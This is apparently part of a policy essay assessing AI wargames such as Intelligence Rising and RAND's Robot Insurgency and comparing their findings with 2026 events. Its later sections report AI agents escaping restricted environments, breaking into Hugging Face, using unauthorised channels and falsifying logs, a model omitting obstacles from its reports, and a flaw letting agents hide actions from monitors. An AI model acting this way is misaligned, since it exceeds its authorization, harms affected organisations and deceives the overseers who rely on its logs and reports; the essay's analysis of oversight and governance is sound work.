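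*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models found ways to avoid war when they set their own aims, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim the result is conclusive. But Intelligence Rising also tells every team how to win, so some of its players' aggression may come from the goals they were given.

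### Tracing the findings of Intelligence Rising

Some findings from Intelligence Rising come close to restating a rule, while others depend almost entirely on what players chose to do.

| Finding | What the design contributed | What players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | Harms pile up unless governments act early | Governments rarely acted early |
| Time runs out for diplomacy | Technology advances faster than the designers expected in reality | Talks often began late |
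| American takeovers are rare | The US team needs extra rolls | The US team usually tried late |
| Treaties break | No shared victory; a private chance to cheat | The decision to cheat |
| Several developers are more dangerous than one | Each system needs its own safety roll | Several teams chose to deploy |
| Nobody delays deployment for safety | A rival may finish first, but the facilitator offers a delay | Every refusal |
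| The Chinese state and company act as one | Very little | Almost everything |

The slowness of governments is the clearest case of a result that the designers expected and built in. Government teams had only two policy actions a turn, and they would probably have regulated more if the designers had allowed four. They could still have regulated early or invested in foresight, but they usually did neither, which is some evidence that early action is hard.

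The fast pace of AI progress in the game makes every goal that needs time look less promising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues can fairly defend that pace for the early turns, since it came close to real events up to 2024. But that match doesn't show whether the last stage of the game, when hurried treaties collapse and wars begin, should take two years or twenty.

American takeovers are rare in the games partly because they require an extra dice roll. With a hypothetical 56% chance of success on each roll, a Chinese takeover that needs one roll would succeed 56% of the time and an American one that needs two would succeed 31% of the time, even if both governments tried equally often. The rule is sensible because Congress and the courts could obstruct a takeover. But since the rule already assumes that obstruction, the games aren't separate evidence that it would happen.

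### Why treaties break so easily in the game

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss, and say that deception is to be expected as a result. The facilitator's private question to each signatory may also encourage cheating. Real leaders can think of cheating without being prompted, but the question makes even players who are happy with the treaty consider it. League and Dawson add that games in general give people a strong bias toward action. Players who honour a treaty have little to do, which can make the game dull for them.

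Adding signatories also makes a defection more likely. If four parties sign and each independently has a 20% chance of cheating, the chance that all four comply is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so at least one cheats 59% of the time. With two signatories, that figure is 36%. These odds are also invented, but they show that a treaty can be fragile even when every party is fairly trustworthy. If each party cheated about a third of the time, 80% of four-party treaties would suffer a defection.

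Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that there was "usually" at least one defection, though most players may have kept their word. With more players, it is more likely that at least one will defect. The same is true outside the game when a treaty needs every signatory to comply, which is a reason to keep the number of parties with dangerous capabilities small. A treaty would be much sturdier if it could survive one party's cheating because inspectors would catch it in time.

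### How separate safety rolls favour a single project

The rule for the final roll has a similar effect. If three teams deploy, each with a 70% chance (again an invented figure) of having a safe system, all three are safe only 34% of the time. If the teams merge into one project with the same odds, the world is safe 70% of the time. Some of the advantage that facilitators saw in combining nationalisation with an international agreement comes from having fewer rolls.

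Rolling separately for each system also treats their failures as unrelated. But companies hire from one another and copy one another's methods, so their systems may share a hidden flaw. At the extreme, if the three systems are either all safe or all unsafe, the chance of a good ending is 70% whether one team deploys or three. The real figure for three teams probably lies between 34%, the result with separate rolls, and 70%, so the game may exaggerate the benefit of a single project.

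The rule could still be broadly right. A single project might also have more time for safety work, which the comparison leaves out. But finding out whether merging AI projects makes the world safer requires evidence about real systems, because the designers had to assume an answer before anybody could play.

### Behaviour that no rule required

The Chinese government and company teams often planned together without being told to. The American teams played by the same rules but bargained with and deceived each other much more, so the difference must come mainly from the players' ideas about the two countries. This is good evidence of what those players believed about China, but people who study Chinese companies would have to judge whether Baidu or DeepSeek would follow Beijing so closely.

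The players' refusal to delay deployment is more striking, because the facilitator offered them a delay and many of them already worried about AI risk. People who worry less might be even less willing to wait.

However, players also have less obvious reasons not to delay. After four hours building a system, they want to see what happens, and they know that the session is about to end and that nobody will die if the gamble fails. A real executive wouldn't know which decision was the last and would have to live with the result, much as players in the social scientists' Cold War Game felt they would have to.

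Statistics make the teams' refusals to delay look more certain than they are. If 43 independent games each gave a team one chance to delay, and no team took it, we could be 95% confident that the true rate of delay was below about 7%. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/43), the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no delays.

The games weren't independent. The same three people ran them, shared lessons and drew players from overlapping social circles. Some games also ended before anyone could deploy. If the 43 games contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the bound rises to 26%. Nobody has estimated how many independent games they are equivalent to, and even with a perfect estimate, the result would apply only to similar players under similar rules.

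At least one team championed AI safety in almost every game, but the choice of players probably made this more common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the champions may have been following their personal convictions or cynically trying to gain soft power. Insurance executives or generals might have championed safety less often.

### Facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the study

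Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped design the game, ran it and then wrote about it. They admit that this meant "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They chose new facilitators through their own professional networks, and they describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

This could affect a finding without any dishonesty. Suppose a facilitator believes that hurried treaties fail. When two teams sign one in the last half hour, the facilitator may make it slightly easier to keep a project secret. If the treaty then breaks, the facilitator remembers it as another example and goes into the next game more convinced. Because the three facilitators compared notes, the belief could also spread to the other two.

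At least 39 of the 43 games included players with expert knowledge of AI, which the researchers say made the actions and stories more realistic. They justify having only four teams by arguing that very few companies and governments can steer AI, so extra players might change little. They also point to the structured process they used to collect their reflections.

Expert players can make the moves more realistic, but the facilitator still decides their outcomes. The argument for four teams has also weakened, since the researchers themselves note that start-ups had built some of the most innovative systems, while the game treated start-ups as outside shocks. They ask readers to keep all these limits in mind and hope that other teams will develop and run their own games so that people can compare the lessons.

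Of the study's 43 games, 33 had a single facilitator: Avin in 12, Gruetzemacher in 11 and Fox in 10. Comparing their games would partly test how much facilitators' rulings affected the results. If treaties broke in most of one facilitator's games and few of another's, that would suggest that rulings matter a great deal. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the researchers haven't published the outcome of each game.

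Even with the outcomes, it would be hard to isolate each facilitator's effect. The list marks eight games as remote, and Gruetzemacher ran seven of them alone. All of Fox's solo games took place in or after August 2022, while half of Avin's took place before 2022. An apparent difference between facilitators could therefore come from whether the games were online or in person, or from whether the players had used ChatGPT. Facilitators noticed that players in the later games knew more about AI risk, and that this pushed the games toward harder problems of racing and coordination.

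### Who sat at the table

Players' professions influenced what they did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players with technical backgrounds focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. A series played mostly by civil servants might therefore have produced more regulation. Players in these 43 games tended to be young, well educated, fairly wealthy and from Europe or North America.

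The players were also more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, although the facilitators doubt that a confident portrayal is necessarily accurate. As they played it, China was usually more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about AI safety. The Chinese team put talent into safety research and discussed safety with American companies. When China won the race, safety risks were often as low as the players could make them.

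This flattering picture deserves a lot of scepticism. Players who know little about Chinese politics may act on their own concerns instead, and these players were often concerned about AI risk. The rules also favour the Chinese team. Elections can overturn the US team's strategy, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no equivalent upheaval for the Chinese team, such as a leadership struggle. The facilitators have grown more accepting of a Chinese victory partly because of how the Chinese team behaved in the game, which may reflect the players' own views more than how the Chinese government would act.

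Participants in the Ottawa workshop, who were also mostly from outside China, imagined the opposite. Some considered Chinese control of a superintelligence the worst possible outcome. The two groups can't both be right, and neither included the people whose behaviour they were predicting.

Some players also often objected to the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators consider this plausible and cite the East India Company as a precedent. Players who find an outcome absurd may not take precautions against it. Such precautions would then be rare because players couldn't imagine needing them, rather than because they thought the policy was bad.

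### How the other exercises favour their own lessons

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts too late for a policy that takes two years to work. The AI can win by persuasion if the facilitator accepts that it is persuasive enough, and no test of current systems shows how persuasive a future one would be. The facilitator also decides whether a clever defence works. One player wished for more accurate responses to creative strategies, because the facilitator had time only for quick judgements.

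A late start and a powerful AI both make human defeat more likely, so shutdowns and treaties are harder to achieve in this exercise. When a policy does succeed, that is somewhat stronger evidence in its favour, unless the organisers also made a government unusually worried and competent, as they did in the game where an American pause succeeded.

RAND's Robot Insurgency runs have the opposite bias, because no plan can fail. Smith and colleagues supplied prepared courses of action and also directed players' attention in ways that could produce agreement. In the first turn, they asked players to consider who was behind the attack, and the scenario described a government already thinking about shutting down digital systems. All four groups then discussed attribution and wanted to shut machines down. This agreement is much less surprising than it would be if players had raised these ideas unprompted.

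Four groups is also a small sample. Even if only 47% of all possible groups would ask for a shutdown, there would be about a 5% chance that the first four all did (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result is just about compatible with fewer than half of groups making that request. The small changes between runs, which were meant to sharpen the discussion, may also have made later groups more alike. Only one group warned about telecommunications, and that warning was probably less influenced by the prepared material.

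Agreement between exercises with opposite biases is stronger evidence than another run of either one. In Intelligence Rising, dice rolls and rival players can ruin a plan, while in RAND's exercises they can't, yet the organisers of both came away wanting governments to have their own technical experts. But many people in this field know each other and read the same work, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between unconnected groups.

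### Can a game test a policy at all?

People who work on wargames have argued about this for more than 60 years. In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones debated the value of crisis games in drafts they circulated within RAND, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine worried that biases would spoil games even as a source of ideas. He also warned that people would probably read a result as a confirmed policy conclusion if it sounded like one. He republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant.

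Schelling, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, defended crisis games. He argued elsewhere that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can think of those things. On this view, a game is worth running if it surprises the person who designed the policy, even if it produces no reliable numbers.

In RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), wargaming researcher Yuna Huh Wong argues that a game can't prove a theory because it has too many variables and leaves out too much of real life. The same players might also get a different result if they played again. But she says a game may disprove a theory by producing a believable series of events that contradicts it, though this depends heavily on the rules and the quality of play.

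Her distinction is useful for AI policy. For example, one claim is that the world will be fine as long as the first AGI is safe. In several games of Intelligence Rising, careful safety work still ended in failure because a rival attacked first. If that story is believable, one example is enough to show that the claim is too strong, however small the sample. But it doesn't show how often rivals would attack, so a claim about a rate, such as "most treaties would fail", needs a different kind of evidence.

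Other researchers also want games to provide that evidence. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) recommends wargames for studying rare events that leave little data, and emphasises how closely the games resemble real decisions. *Next-generation wargames*, by Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, helped start a move toward experimental games, in which researchers control the conditions and compare players' choices.

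A reviewer for ISSF, an academic forum on international security, cautions that a wargame may be more lifelike than a survey but still not lifelike enough to support claims about the real world. League and Dawson support the experimental approach, but they found that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed lacked adequate statistics or enough control runs for comparison. They blame this largely on limited resources.

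Banks, in *Admitting What we Know*, points out that the experimental standard, with strict controls and many repetitions, has little to do with how people play most wargames. The standard has also been criticized for having too narrow an idea of science. This criticism is reasonable, because researchers who had to wait for 40 controlled games before learning anything would lose many useful surprises. But only repeated, controlled play could justify quoting a failure rate.

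The Sigma games, which American officials played between 1962 and 1967, are the best evidence that games can produce robust lessons. According to War on the Rocks, the organisers changed the scenario, the rules and the players, yet the games repeatedly predicted that bombing campaigns in Vietnam would lead to a quagmire. That prediction is therefore unlikely to have come from a particular scenario, set of rules or group of players. There is little evidence that the games changed American decisions.

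The Sigma series is famous partly because its findings were right, and people may have forgotten other series that were consistent but wrong. It is still a sensible standard for AI games. No finding about AI treaties or pauses has yet been tested through a comparable series of deliberate changes.

### Changing the rules

The most direct way to find out whether a rule produced a result is to change the rule and play again. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game that researchers could rerun with key variables changed. It included a system for recording play so that they could analyse it later.

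The organisers of Intelligence Rising could run some games with a victory that all four teams can share and others without one. If treaties broke just as often in both, the zero-sum rules would be a much less likely explanation for the broken treaties. The organisers could also stop asking signatories whether they want to cheat and see who raises the subject. Each change would need its own games, since combining them would make it hard to tell which one mattered.

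Suppose treaties survive 30% of the time under the current rules and 60% of the time with a shared victory. The organisers would need about 42 games with a treaty under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At four and a half hours each, those 84 games would take about 380 hours, almost twice the playing time of the whole study.

A faster approach would be to begin with the treaty already signed and play only the last two turns. Each session would take about an hour, so all 84 would take about 84 hours. Players would not have built trust with each other, which might make them quicker to cheat. Gruetzemacher believes that shortening the game spoils it, but his objection concerns a game meant to teach. Slight artificiality matters less in a comparison between two rules, as long as it is the same under both.

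AI models could help choose which rules to test with human players. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying whether players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu of actions or invent their own. A large effect would be a good reason to test that rule with people before other rules, though a rule that makes no difference to several models might still affect people.

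### Exchanging facilitators and players

Organisers could measure the effect of facilitators in an afternoon, without players, by asking ten people to rule independently on the same written moves. One move might be China trying to hide a data centre from inspectors. If the ten estimates of its chance of success range from 10% to 80%, any finding about hidden data centres depends mainly on who runs the game.

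The next step would be for the groups that run these exercises to exchange facilitators. Someone from RAND could run Intelligence Rising, for example, and someone from Intelligence Rising could run the AI Futures exercise. It would be even better to include a few facilitators who think AGI is decades away or that warnings of AI catastrophe are overblown. If treaties still broke and the leading team still refused to wait, the facilitators' opinions would be a much less likely explanation.

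Players need the same variety. Wong notes that organisers who develop a concept don't usually invite people hostile to it, and that participants may feel pressure to give a sponsor the expected result. An organiser who hopes to show that pauses work should therefore invite people who expect them to fail. Chinese officials may be unavailable, but specialists who have spent years studying the Chinese government would be clearly better than amateurs.

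Players may not always need to be experts. Wong considers players' knowledge extremely important, but Green's students did well at predicting ordinary disputes after reading a short description. Expertise may matter more in some scenarios than in others, since most people understand a pay dispute but few understand how the Chinese leadership would discuss a rival's AI system. Organisers could test this by giving the same scenario to specialists and to students.

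### Recording outcomes in advance

Before the first turn, organisers could write down what counts as a pause, a broken treaty and a safe ending. Otherwise, a facilitator can later call the same confused final half hour a collapsed treaty or a successful delay. Organisers could also record what the facilitators expect to happen. If the facilitators predicted that nine out of ten treaties would be broken, and nine were, a sceptic could reasonably ask how much their rulings had contributed to that result.

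According to the Hoover Institution, some organisations have changed the rules of games to influence the outcome and leaked results that helped their cause. There is no sign that the organisers of the AI exercises have done this, but publicly committing to the rules beforehand would protect honest organisers from suspicion.

It would also let others repeat the work. Schneider, a researcher at the Hoover Institution, had to publish both the design and the data when she reported on a series of games she had run for three years. She says the US Department of Defense generally doesn't do this. Where secrecy or the Chatham House Rule protects individuals, organisers could still publish the rules, the rulings and an anonymised list of outcomes.

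Intelligence Rising could do much of this with only a small change to the form that facilitators fill in after a game. Four more questions would be enough to start with: whether anyone signed a treaty, whether anyone broke it, whether a team had the chance to delay deployment, and whether it took that chance. Wong suggests also asking in the discussion after a game, while players' memories are fresh, what would have to be true for the group's conclusions to be wrong.

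## How the games' patterns compare with real events

Several events in 2026 resembled things that players did or faced in the games. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model it had planned to release, its AI agents broke into another company's systems, governments responded with laws and promises, and the United States and China agreed to talk about AI. These events could not have influenced the games, because the 43 games of Intelligence Rising ended in July 2024 and RAND ran Robot Insurgency in 2025.

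An event that matches a game's prediction does not show that the game is realistic, because a careless game can make the same prediction. Suppose a realistic game gives an 80% chance that governments will act late, and a careless one gives 70% because its designers follow the news. If governments do act late, someone who thought the game equally likely to be realistic or careless should raise their confidence that it is realistic only from 50% to 53%.

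A mismatch with a real event doesn't refute a game either, since most of the facilitators' findings are about what usually happens. Suppose one person believes that four out of five treaties fail and another believes that half do. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should lower their confidence in the first from 50% to about 29% after seeing one treaty survive. But a single surviving treaty would refute the claim that treaties never survive, provided it is the kind of treaty the claim was meant to cover.

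### Companies that never delay deployment

No team in the 43 games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. If real companies behave the same way, a developer with close competitors will release a new system even when its own tests suggest the system is unsafe.

OpenAI held back its work in four ways in 2026.

| What OpenAI held back | When | What OpenAI did before moving on |
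|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced in August | Strengthened its research environments, tested their defences and extended its monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Ran smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Had AI agents try to break out of its research environments, then fixed the flaws they found |
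| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then cancelled | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

In its August announcement, OpenAI said it had slowed down because its safety standards must stay ahead of its models' abilities. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Staff are expected to stop an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so short pauses have become part of ordinary work.

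OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. In the tests that followed, OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no easy way for the agents to do this without its monitors detecting them. The pause therefore produced useful safety work despite lasting only 11 days.

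These training pauses don't contradict the games, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues also saw teams pause before anyone had a finished system.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better counterexample to the claim that AI companies never hold back a model when safety tests go badly, because OpenAI had a model and a planned release date. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed its safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. These are commercial faults too, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, but OpenAI still gave up a release while in close competition with Anthropic.

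The case of GPT-6.1 Astra does not contradict the narrower claim about the last turn of a race. Nobody has suggested that the model was radically transformative AI or that its release would have ended the race. OpenAI could also keep earning money while it waited, because on 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price.

The delay was also short. OpenAI released the replacement less than two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, while a turn in Intelligence Rising represents two years. If a team has to wait a full turn, it gives up far more by delaying than OpenAI did, so we can't tell from the game whether the same team would have accepted a seven-week delay.

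A company that is ahead of its rivals can pause and lose only part of its lead, while a team that waits on the last turn of the game may lose everything to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's position was much closer to the first case, even if its lead over Anthropic was small or non-existent, because a rival's better product in October would not have settled the future. There is no publicly known case that would fairly test the game's finding, which would require a company that believes its next system will be decisive, fears that a competitor will deploy first and has serious doubts about safety.

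Anthropic's behaviour fits the game better. In February 2026, the company removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Fear of a rival is also the most plausible reason the players refused to wait.

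But this isn't a fair test of deployment either, because removing a pledge shows that Anthropic didn't want to bind itself in advance, not that it would release a system it believed to be dangerous. OpenAI's pauses suggest that companies may do more after an incident than they will promise beforehand. This is somewhat reassuring, but a pause would come too late if the incident were a catastrophe.

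It is also unclear how much cancelling the release achieved, because the model OpenAI later released in its place has at least some of the same kind of problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the replacement's system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests, and notes that the model still leaves known obstacles out of some of its reports. The model also meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

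### Not knowing who is behind an attack

Players in Robot Insurgency spent their first turn arguing about who was behind an attack that turned out to be the work of AI agents. If that scenario is realistic, the victims of such an attack won't know at first who is responsible and may have to respond before they find out.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, followed this pattern. It lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). In RAND's scenario, the committee learns about a week after the attack that AI agents are responsible. The similar timing is a coincidence, because RAND chose the interval to suit a two-hour exercise.

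OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. It says an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and got onto the internet. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents broke into the platform and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Investigators depend on logs, so attribution may become harder as agents get better at forging them.

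The real attack supports the scenario's premise, but it is a poor test of the players' decisions. Nobody died, and a break-in at one company gave the US government much less reason to consider military action than the scenario's attack, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The real case therefore can't show whether a cabinet would wait for evidence or blame China too soon.

The real case was also easier to solve because the agents came from a known company, which could examine its own records and hire outside investigators to check its conclusions. In Robot Insurgency, nobody controls the agents, so no company can search its records and admit responsibility.

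This difference suggests that the quickest way to identify rogue agents may be to ask their developer. RAND's players, who mostly asked for better government intelligence, may have underestimated this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations might not have discovered the source on their own. A company that feared lawsuits, or one in a hostile country, might look less carefully or keep what it found to itself. Governments that want faster attribution could therefore require developers to keep records of what their agents do and to report serious incidents.

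### Late governments and neglected audits

Government teams in Intelligence Rising usually acted after harms had appeared, and they rarely prioritized audits. If real governments behave the same way, serious incidents will happen before they adopt strong rules, and officials will rely on companies' own accounts of their systems.

The American federal government has behaved much like this. Weeks before his September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, to stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. On 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", the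 Associated Press reported.

The accord fits the prediction of late action and partly contradicts the prediction about audits, since it includes an auditor. It would contradict the audit prediction more strongly if a company that refused an audit or ignored its results faced a penalty.

Some governments have gone further, requiring AI audits or legislating before a disaster, although the games might suggest that governments never do either. Illinois has passed a law on AI audits. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, and now has new powers to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models.

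But neither Illinois nor the EU is a team in Intelligence Rising, where each government has only two policy actions a turn. A real country has many legislatures and agencies working at once, so one legislature can pass an audit law while the president is busy with a trade dispute or an election. The game's finding may describe the US federal government well, but it should not be extended to all governments. In the early free-form games, teams without power over advanced AI rarely changed the outcome. Illinois's and the EU's power over advanced AI depends on whether companies change their systems everywhere to comply with their laws.

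It is too early to judge the laws by their results. A law can require an audit without ensuring that the auditor is competent, independent or able to examine the most advanced systems. Useful evidence would be a case where an audit found a serious danger and a government made the company fix it.

A voluntary review at OpenAI is a partial example of such a case. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers it told had not verified the fixes.

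The games produced almost no evidence on whether audits work, so this one review is valuable. It shows that outsiders can find serious flaws in a leading laboratory when the company gives them access. It also suggests that a law or a future game should include the right for auditors to return and check the repairs. However, OpenAI volunteered for the review, so it is weak evidence of what auditors would find at a company with something to hide.

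It is hard to test the games against the timing of government action because the rules of Intelligence Rising already assume that governments act slowly. That assumption has largely been right for the US federal government so far, which is evidence for the designers' judgement more than for anything the players discovered.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In Intelligence Rising, serious negotiations between the United States and China often began near the end of the game, and hurried agreements often collapsed. Real talks between the two countries have also been slow and fragile, but they began earlier than that pattern would suggest.

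The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A meeting in Switzerland the following year went badly. Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and wanted to discuss export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that China naturally sees an American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

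In November 2024, after the Democrats lost the presidential election, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he says it showed little interest. His account closely resembles the games in which a new Republican president dropped a Democrat's strategy.

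The Trump administration then changed its mind in spring 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed the US and Chinese governments. Officials began exploring an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May. Players in the games also tended to negotiate once the danger was obvious. But people still controlled Mythos, so the governments had more time to talk than players would have in a crisis on the last turn.

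At their summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the president's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls it an AI dialogue. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders did not sign a formal agreement on AI.

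In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The talks were still due as of 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

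The agreement shows that the two countries can cooperate on AI before the last moment. But it doesn't test the finding that treaties break. In the games, teams broke promises to slow down or share development, and they had a lot to gain from cheating. Neither country has promised to slow down in this agreement. A government could fail to report an incident, but it would gain much less from that than from secretly building the most advanced AI.

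Nobody can yet say whether the real talks are late. A game has a final turn, so a facilitator can see afterward that negotiations began 20 minutes before the end. Talks that took three years to produce an incident channel will look dangerously slow if radically transformative AI arrives in 2028, but early if it arrives in 2045.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He said China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In the AI 2027 games, by contrast, China's weak position made it eager for a deal when Washington wanted a pause. Both could be true, since a country that expects to lose has more reason to accept limits than one that still hopes to win.

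The channel also closely resembles the line to Beijing that RAND's players wanted, so a future crisis could test one of their most practical requests. For the channel to work, each government first has to hear about incidents from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need systems that require major developers to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

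Experts suggest very different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, while a high one might stop them from communicating until the harm was done.

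Even if a well-staffed channel had existed in July, the US government could not have used it to explain whose agents were responsible until OpenAI worked that out, a week after the attack ended. A week might be too long in a military crisis. The channel's value therefore depends partly on domestic rules that require companies to monitor their agents and report quickly, which governments can introduce without waiting for a treaty.
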